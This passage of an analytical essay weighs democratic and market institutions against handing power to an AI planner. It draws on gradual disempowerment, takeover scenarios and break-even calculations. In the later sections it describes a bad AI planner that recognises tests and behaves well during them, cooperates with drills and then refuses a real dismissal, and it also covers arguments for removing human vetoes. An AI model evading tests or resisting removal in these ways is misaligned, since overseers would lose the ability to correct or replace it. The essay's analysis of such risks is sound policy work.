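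Their other arguments do not require voters to be wise. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in a 2003 book, assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs. A monarch may depend on just over half of a small nobility. A dictator may hold elections in which millions vote but need the support of only a few generals. An elected leader needs about half the voters.

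The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader spends public money. Suppose a country has ten million people and $100 million to spend. The leader could build a clean water system worth $30 to each person or divide the money among supporters. A dictator who needs 1,000 officers can give each of them $100,000, which they will much prefer to clean water. A leader who needs five million voters could give each of them only $20, so the water system is the better way to win their support. Here, even a leader who doesn't care about anyone's health would choose the water system if the winning coalition had more than about 3.3 million members.

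In their paper, Goldstein and Salib saw no obvious reason why AI would weaken this incentive, but they discussed one in an interview about the paper. If loyal AI systems ran the bureaucracy and the army, a ruler might not need a human winning coalition, and autocracies could compete better with democracies. A president who can safely ignore the election result no longer needs five million voters. If the president needs only the 20 people who maintain the machines, the president could give each of them $5 million.

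They also argue that democracy makes promises credible. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modeled a conflict between a rich elite and a poor majority that can sometimes threaten to revolt. Suppose each poor person expects a revolt to be worth $10 a year, after allowing for the damage and the risk of losing. The elite promises each of them $25 a year to prevent it. But the poor know that the elite will pay only when a revolt is possible, perhaps one year in five, so the promise is worth about $5 a year, and they revolt. If the elite instead gives them the vote, the poor can set taxes every year, including years when no revolt is possible, so even $12 a year is enough to prevent a revolt.

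This argument depends on the threat of revolt, which an automated army might end. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology could also give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons, so leaders might have more reason to fear a revolt. They add that AI agents with aims of their own might demand a share of the wealth from rulers who depended on them. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because citizens with such weapons would endanger one another as well as their leaders, and a ruler who bargained with AI agents might share the wealth with them but not with citizens.

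Elections also let people remove a bad government without bloodshed. Voters who know nothing about housing policy can still notice that rents have doubled. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more when nobody knows which policies suit an unfamiliar world, and when a dictator might live for centuries. It is probably their best argument for democracy, because it holds even if voters are ignorant and leaders are selfish, though it does require leaders who lose elections to leave office.

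Elected legislatures help people with different values to compromise, while rights protect minorities from the majority. A future population might include AI systems and digital copies of human minds, with a wider range of aims to reconcile. Voting would need new rules, because AI systems are easy to copy. A company that could create a billion voters who shared its opinions could win any election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that merely serve a particular person, capping the share of votes that AI systems can cast, or limiting how fast they multiply.

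They therefore defend a reformed version of present institutions. A constitution that caps AI votes is as untested as an AI planner, so Demsetz's demand for evidence applies to both. But the reform is a much smaller step, and voters could probably amend it if it went badly.

### Would governments still need people?

Markets and elected governments are a feasible alternative only if they can survive alongside advanced AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they may not, even if AI improves slowly and never rebels. People influence a society directly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because it needs their work. Labor has received about 60% of American output for over a century. Governments need workers to tax, clerks to staff offices and soldiers to fight, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Dictators also depend on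 soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

AI could remove these reasons one at a time. A firm replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and an army automates because its enemy has. Those who hold back lose ground, and the companies that profit from automation use their money to influence laws and public opinion. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose all real influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that this loss could be permanent.

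The cost of labor has limited even very repressive governments. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) notes that East Germany's secret police, near the end of the regime, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. An AI could watch every citizen for a fraction of that cost. The paper also cites a study of government purchases in China that found local unrest increased demand for facial recognition.

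AI can help citizens watch their rulers too. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched a project whose software flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also reports an experiment in which people who used AI to research political questions became better informed. But ordinary internet searches helped about as much, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI will shift power to citizens.

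Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but matter less and less. Consumer spending is now about 70% of the American economy. If people's spending tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be much richer, but their spending would fall to about 2% of the economy. Businesses would then have little reason to make what people want.

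Goldstein and Salib reply that voters will not let this happen. If AI displaces most workers, most voters will want redistribution, and a government can move as much purchasing power to them as it likes. People would then remain the economy's main customers even if AI did nearly all the work. *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI* (frmsaul, 2026) adds that voters now tolerate inequality partly because they believe it produces growth, and that they will have no reason to tolerate it once AI does all the work and allocates all the capital.

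Kulveit and colleagues anticipated redistribution and think it moves the problem elsewhere. A government funded by its workers depends on them, but this dependence reverses if the government pays its citizens from taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can ignore their citizens.

Goldstein and Salib object that the comparison misuses the theory of rentier states. In the work they cite, a rentier state's income has to come from outside the domestic economy, and only a few people are needed to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. They think it matters little that the tax would fall on capital instead of labor. They also point to Norway, which has a lot of oil and a responsive government.

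Goldstein and Salib are right about the definition, and Norway shows that resource wealth does not have to destroy democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks. Goldstein and Salib's comparison between taxing capital and taxing labor also gives too little weight to how much easier capital is to seize. A government cannot seize the skills of a million striking nurses, but it can seize a data center whose owners strike, and if AI can operate the machines, it may not need the owners.

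Goldstein and Salib argue that if one private company owned all the AI, an elected government could easily expropriate it and share the proceeds. But if seizure is that easy, the owners' threat to stop production gives citizens little protection from a government that no longer answers to voters. A government that had expropriated the company would also own its main source of income, like the Gulf states that Goldstein and Salib contrast with democracies.

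Broad ownership would protect people better, and Goldstein and Salib fairly complain that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about who owns the AI. A government would find it harder to seize machines from forty million households than from one company, at least if the households could physically switch their machines off. Shares in a distant data center would offer less protection.

The timing of redistribution may matter too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but catastrophic case in which AI ends the mutual dependence between elites and workers. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, accepts the comparison with rentier states and urges governments to pass such taxes while they still have an incentive to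 do so. In their interview, Goldstein and Salib called AI-specific taxes misguided and preferred ordinary taxes and transfers. Passing either kind of tax early would help only if a later government could not easily repeal it.

*Position* also claims that most people in rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong, and the mistake matters because many of their citizens live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

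The two sides also disagree about wages. Goldstein and Salib note that human work might stay valuable because customers prefer a human performer or nurse. Comparative advantage, which Thompson also relied on, could keep wages up too, unless AI and people compete for the same scarce energy and land. They think economists need to model these effects more carefully before predicting the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one scenario in which wages rise for years as AI makes people more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore fit both views.

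*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The assumption is important because disempowerment might stop halfway if mass unemployment led voters to restrict AI while armies and tax offices still depended on people. AI has so far kept improving quickly, but that is only weak evidence about how voters would react to losing their jobs.

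### What if one project gets too far ahead?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of influence, which would at least give voters time to respond. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, is more worried about a sudden loss. The online commenter who asked about a benevolent overlord was responding to an earlier essay, in which Dickens argued that superintelligence would end liberal democracy "by strong default", even if it were aligned and a democracy had built it.

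The argument is that superintelligence could end the balance of power. Today, the most powerful person in the world is not overwhelmingly stronger than the tenth most powerful. If a president tries to cancel an election, generals, judges, governors and striking workers can resist, and some may succeed. But whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat them all. The head of a military research program could refuse an order from Congress, and Congress could not enforce it. People would keep their rights only as long as those who controlled the AI allowed it.

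If Dickens is right, there may be no real choice between an AI planner and a democracy that also has a superintelligence, because the democracy would survive only with the permission of whoever controls the AI. This would be true even if its officials were capable and its voters well informed.

Dickens considers a plan to keep the balance in which developers give everyone an AI assistant that falls short of superintelligence, then repeatedly improve it slightly and distribute the new version. Each version must be too weak to defeat all the copies of the last one. If a developer has a tenth as much computing power as everyone else combined, a model three times as effective as the last would not let it dominate them, but one 20 times as effective would. Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of working, doesn't consider it easier than an international treaty to pause development, and prefers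 the treaty. Both would need monitoring of computer chips and a way to stop anyone who broke the rules.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a related fear, that one dominant institution could use AI to make its values permanent. They point out that no institution has ever had unchallenged military and economic power, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent any institution from gaining it. They see no obvious path from advanced AI in a democracy to such an institution, and ask why so many different groups would agree to create one.

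Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a path to world government without their agreement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The first project to build it would decide whose instructions it follows. If AGI then quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm its rivals and prevent anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, and could share power or keep it.

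Forethought, a research organization where Goldstein is a visiting scholar, presents this as one possibility among several. Whether it happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project needs chips or other help from outsiders. Competitors might catch up, or existing governments might adapt to AGI without much disruption. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment to get access. Goldstein and Salib's argument works well in those cases, but it leaves out what would stop a project that had already gained an overwhelming lead.

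To prepare for that case, Forethought compares arrangements that could exist. It prefers a government project to a private one, because companies are not designed to hold political power and a chief executive might sideline the board. It prefers several governments to one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by all countries, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power.

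Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of a strong leader or the military ruling their own country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The survey is relevant, but people's views about their own country may not predict well how their governments would run an international project.

Forethought also suggests fixed voting shares for each member, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The coalition would give non-member countries major benefits and assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. The arrangement would be temporary. Members would renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of Intelsat, an international satellite organization, once did, but with the help of better AI.

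The promise to renegotiate is the weakest part of the plan. Intelsat's members could rely on the balance of power between states, but a project that had disarmed everyone else could ignore both its deadline and its assurances to outsiders. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's account had the same problem, because its promise was credible only while the poor could revolt. Having several governments in control helps if each can stop the AI without the others' consent, but much less if whoever holds the passwords can exclude the rest.

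### Facts and values

Most of these disagreements are about facts. People with the same values could disagree about whether a second developer would catch up within months, whether an army could operate without human soldiers, or whether a government funded by taxes from AI would still listen to voters. Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic than their critics on most of these questions, and evidence could in principle change either side's mind.

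Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose everyone knew that people in 2100 would be ten times richer and have no influence over how the world was run. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an enormous loss of human potential. Goldstein and Salib judge institutions mainly by how well they satisfy people's preferences, so by their standard the loss depends on how much people want influence compared with wealth. Someone who thinks self-government is valuable for its own sake would reject the trade even if most people were happy with it.

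Goldstein and Salib also don't think a good future depends on people becoming morally better, because markets can serve selfish people well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees, and believes good outcomes ultimately require some powerful agents who are trying to bring them about. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their view fits a preference-based theory of welfare better than theories based on pleasure, art or friendship. Under those theories, an efficient market could keep supplying people with things that do them little good.

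The comparison also depends on whose welfare counts. Dickens points out that liberal societies have done little for animals, and that no one is likely to give factory-farmed chickens their own superintelligent assistants. Forethought notes that neither a coalition of democracies nor a worldwide one would represent animals, digital minds or future people, who may greatly outnumber everyone alive today. Markets and elections respond to those who can pay or vote, so an institution could do very well by both standards and still fail most of the beings it affects.

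## How should the choice be made when a mistake may be permanent?

People have to choose institutions before they can settle those disagreements, and some choices would be hard to undo. Goldstein and Salib illustrate the problem with two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This strategy has a 20% chance of success, and success would achieve 50% of the value that is physically possible. The second, liberal strategy keeps markets and democracy and is certain to achieve 45%. The first achieves only 10% on average, so the liberal strategy is much better.

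The example assumes that a failed seizure of power is worth zero and that liberal institutions are certain to last. The first assumption favors the seizure, because failure could leave a tyranny worth less than zero, and the second favors liberal institutions. Both need a closer look when the alternative is an AI planner.

### Viatopia

Goldstein and Salib aimed their example at viatopia, a goal that the philosopher William MacAskill proposed in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is a society well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody in it yet knows what such a future would look like. A teenager who has not chosen a career can still know that a good education keeps options open. Similarly, MacAskill thinks a society can seek abundance, safety from catastrophe and good ways of settling arguments before it knows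 its ultimate goal.

Formally, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In Goldstein and Salib's example, only a successful seizure of power reaches this threshold. Someone who cared only about the chance of reaching it would gamble on seizing power, even though the gamble's expected value is less than a quarter of the alternative's.

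This is a good objection to using the threshold as a decision rule, but MacAskill offers viatopia as a "north star" and does not tell people to maximize their chance of reaching it. His definition also covers a society's whole history, so someone who accepts it can deny that a future brought about by a dictator is near-best. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which strategy a supporter of viatopia would choose.

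### The break-even chance

A simple formula shows how confident people would need to be in an AI planner. Let L be the value of keeping liberal institutions, S the value of a good planner, F the value of a bad one, and p the chance that the planner turns out well. On average, installing the planner is worth p × S + (1 − p) × F. This equals L when p is

p* = (L − F) / (S − F)

If the chance of a good planner is above p*, installing it is better on average.

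On the scale used here, the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth about 0. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defines such a scale through gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is as good as getting the other for certain. If a future is worth −100, a 50% chance of it, with the best future otherwise, is no better than extinction. A planner might produce such a future by keeping enormous numbers of people in misery.

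Suppose L is 45 and S is 90. If a bad planner is worth 0, the break-even chance is 50%. If it is worth −100, the break-even chance is 145/190, or about 76%.

If people could remove a bad planner 80% of the time and return society to L, F would average 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 100 = 16, and the break-even chance would fall to about 39%. Liberal institutions might not last either. If they have a 60% chance of lasting and are otherwise worth 0, L falls to 27, and the break-even chance is about 67% when a bad planner can't be removed.

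| Assumptions | L | S | F | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad planner is as bad as extinction | 45 | 90 | 0 | 50% |
| A bad planner is much worse than extinction | 45 | 90 | −100 | 76% |
| The same, but people can remove it 80% of the time | 45 | 90 | 16 | 39% |
| No removal, and liberal institutions last with 60% probability | 27 | 90 | −100 | 67% |
| No removal, and liberal institutions achieve almost nothing | 1 | 90 | −100 | 53% |

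All these numbers are illustrative, and people disagree widely about L. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill expects that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes guesses in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) which imply that a future without a handoff to AI would achieve less than 1% of what is possible, mainly because few people would use the resources of space to do as much good as they could. If L is 1 and a bad planner is worth 0, even a 2% chance of a good planner justifies the gamble. But if a bad planner is worth −100, the chance of a good one still has to be above 53%.

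Valuing the collapse of liberal institutions at 0 may be too generous. *By Strong Default ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* predicts a global dictatorship in practice, whoever builds superintelligence. If that dictatorship is worth −100, L becomes 0.6 × 45 − 0.4 × 100 = −13, and the break-even chance drops to 46%. Robust political economy would require the same suspicion of the planner. If a planner that starts well has a 10% chance of going permanently bad, S falls from 90 to 71. With L back at 45, the break-even chance rises to 85%.

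The chance of removing a bad planner matters most in this example. Writing the break-even point as odds makes the reason clearer:

p* / (1 − p*) = (chance that a bad planner stays) × (L − F) / (S − L)

The whole potential loss is multiplied by the chance that a bad planner stays. If people could remove bad planners 95% of the time, the break-even chance would be only 14%, even though a bad planner that stayed would be worth −100.

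But removal may not undo all the damage. If it returned society to 20 instead of 45, the break-even chance at an 80% removal rate would rise from 39% to 52%. People might also remove a good planner because it made a correct but unpopular decision. In a conversation with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast" by giving up the power to take back control. But if people wrongly removed 30% of good planners, the break-even chance would rise only from 39% to 48%, far below the 76% when nobody can remove a planner.

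### The value of waiting

Those calculations assume that people choose only once, but people could also wait and learn more. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping future options open has its own value when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Economists call this quasi-option value. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) quotes a definition of it as the net benefit people lose by ignoring what they could gain from delaying a decision and learning in the meantime.

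Suppose a planner has an 80% chance of being good, and a bad one would be worth −100 and could never be removed. Installing it now is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 100 = 52 on average, which is better than the 45 from keeping liberal institutions. But suppose ten years of tests would expose half of all bad planners, and the delay would reduce the expected value by 5. Society would then have an 80% chance of getting a good planner, a 10% chance of keeping its liberal institutions, and a 10% chance of getting a bad planner. That is worth 72 + 4.5 − 10 − 5 = 61.5, so waiting is better than installing the planner now.

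*Metis AI* argues that calculations of expected value systematically give too little weight to this benefit. That is true of calculations that leave out the option of waiting, but the one in the example includes it. Waiting is not always better. If the tests exposed no bad planners, perhaps because the planners recognized the tests and behaved well, society would lose 5 by waiting and gain nothing.

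A small trial may teach people more than waiting does. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that waits learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices, while one that runs a pilot can find out at limited cost. Bentham's Bulldog likewise wants AIs to make good low-stakes decisions, such as how to run a company, before anyone trusts them with larger ones.

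*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also warns that a decision made in stages is a real option only if people have a credible right to choose later, a limit on what they can lose, and a later decision that still matters. A county that lets an AI schedule its school buses for a year probably meets all three conditions. A trial of a superintelligent planner might not, if the planner could use its position in one county to gain power elsewhere.

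Bentham's Bulldog objects that leaving power with people can be irreversible too, since people have sometimes kept harmful institutions for a very long time. On this view, it is not obvious that keeping humans in control, with the option of handing power to AI later, is safer than handing it over now with the option of taking it back. The answer depends on whether those in control would give up power. An elected government that receives good evidence for an AI planner can still install it next year, although it might refuse out of self-interest. A bad planner has more reason to hold on to power and may be much harder to overrule. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this worry and would like an early handoff to include a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control.

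### One planner's mistakes

Separate governments and firms make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose ten countries choose their own farming policies, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a famine. On average one country has a famine, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. The other countries can send food, and the country with the famine can copy their policies. If one planner sets farming policy for all ten and has the same 10% chance of error, there is a 10% chance that all ten have a famine and none can help the others.

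Markets offer similar protection when one firm's bad guess doesn't stop a rival from making a better one. MacAskill mentions a political version, Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", as one possible viatopia. In it, different communities pursue their own ideals, and people are free to leave any of them.

Separate control by different countries helps less when one country's mistake can harm everyone. If each of ten countries has an independent 1% chance of releasing a deadly engineered virus, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. A single planner with a 1% chance of the same mistake would be safer. The benefits of separate control are therefore a stronger reason to oppose a single planner for farming or schools than to oppose a common authority over dangerous viruses. Separate control also helps less if all ten governments rely on the same AI.

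### Sharing power with an AI

People can give an AI some authority without giving it full authority. For example, an elected legislature could let an AI propose laws and then decide whether to pass them. Goldstein and Salib prefer this to forcing society to obey an AI's moral conclusions, but they suspect that an AI with unfamiliar ideals would struggle to persuade voters and so might have little effect.

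Bentham's Bulldog thinks a human veto would do harm once AIs make better decisions than people. Giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the greatest chess players in history, would not improve his play. The comparison is fair if everyone already knows that the AI is wise and good. But a veto is most useful when people doubt the AI's aims, and nobody doubts that a chess player is trying to win.

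Suppose a human veto would reduce the value of a good planner from 90 to 70, because people would block some of its best ideas, but raise the value of a bad one from −100 to 20. If the value of ordinary institutions, L, is 45, a planner subject to the veto is better than ordinary institutions if its chance of being good is above 50%. Removing the veto is an improvement only if that chance is above about 86%. Between those figures, the planner subject to the veto is the best of the three options.

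It is best only if the veto works. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) compares a government that always approves an AI's proposals to a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a similar point using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. If an AI gives a town council three budgets and all three close the library, the council can choose freely among them without considering whether to keep the library open.

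According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Giving every decision that much attention would be slow. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on using AI to improve democracy, suggests reserving human approval for essential decisions, such as whether to let AI into a new area of government. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) would require real human authority over decisions with irreversible consequences, however capable the AI becomes. Concentrating attention on irreversible decisions is sensible, but someone still has to recognize them, and the information needed to do so may be available only to the AI.

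Another possibility is to delegate a limited task for a limited time. Legislatures already do this with expert agencies. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on that experience to recommend that AI systems give reasons for their decisions and that the public take part in making the rules. It also warns that legislatures will lose the benefit of delegating if they intervene too often.

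*Delegation Rights* (2026) sets out stricter conditions for AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts. Permission should be explicit, limited to one task, and revocable without closing the account. Otherwise, delegation starts to resemble a transfer of the account. A government could apply the same test to a pension system by asking whether it could stop using the AI and still pay pensions later that week.

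Governments could also consult several competing AIs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests acting only on plans that the leading companies' models all support, while investigators check for collusion. Three independent checks would stop more bad plans than one, but they would also stop more good ones. If each of three models independently approved 90% of good plans, requiring unanimity would block about 27% of them.

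The models' errors may not be independent, because the models learn from similar material. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that AI models in Japan advised left-wing voters to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of the party's website but little from newspapers or other parties. Asking a second model would not have helped much. The essay also describes an experiment in which small changes in wording reversed an AI's advice on shareholder votes. And a citizen might not be able to rely on an AI to pursue a complaint against the company that made it.

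In an interview, Goldstein and Salib said they would rather give votes to AIs that have their own values than defer to AI completely. Bentham's Bulldog sees political rights for AIs as one of the more promising routes to a handoff of power, because digital minds could eventually outnumber people. Giving AIs votes could therefore be a way to share power or to give it up, depending on whether people limited the AIs' share of the vote and could keep that limit in place.

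### Could people still take back control?

A legal power to dismiss an AI is of little use if nobody can do its work. The forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that people should not dismantle their own institutions, because AIs might return control to them, perhaps after concluding that the handoff was a mistake. A commenter replies that institutions can continue to exist formally while the people in them lose the necessary skills. Officials who only review an AI's plans get no practice making their own. If the AI does well, nobody notices the loss, and keeping trained people in reserve looks like a waste of money.

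*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses the term "retained option value" for how far one can still change course in practice after committing resources. Whether an alternative is feasible depends on the time available, the resources, and the standard of service people will accept. Suppose a pension office has 5,000 clerks when it adopts an AI and 50 ten years later. The government might be able to replace the AI within three years, but not by the next payday. If such dependence reduced the chance of removing a bad planner from 80% to 20%, the break-even chance in the earlier example would rise from 39% to 72%. The government should therefore use the chance of removal it expects to have in ten years, not the chance on the day it installs the AI.

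A government could measure its dependence on the AI by running the pension office without it for a week each year. If payments stopped, the government could hire more clerks or take some work away from the AI. The comparison with ordinary institutions should include the cost of these exercises and the extra staff, because the AI may not be cheaper once they are counted.

Such a drill would not show whether the AI would resist a real dismissal. Kokotajlo distinguishes letting AIs make decisions from trusting them, which means putting them in a position where they could take over if they chose to. A good planner in that position might step down when asked, but a bad one could cooperate with every drill and then refuse a real dismissal. The 80% in the formula is the chance of removing a bad planner, so a good planner's willingness to leave does not support that figure. If people could remove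 a planner only with its consent, they should assume that a bad one would stay, and the break-even chance would return to 76%.
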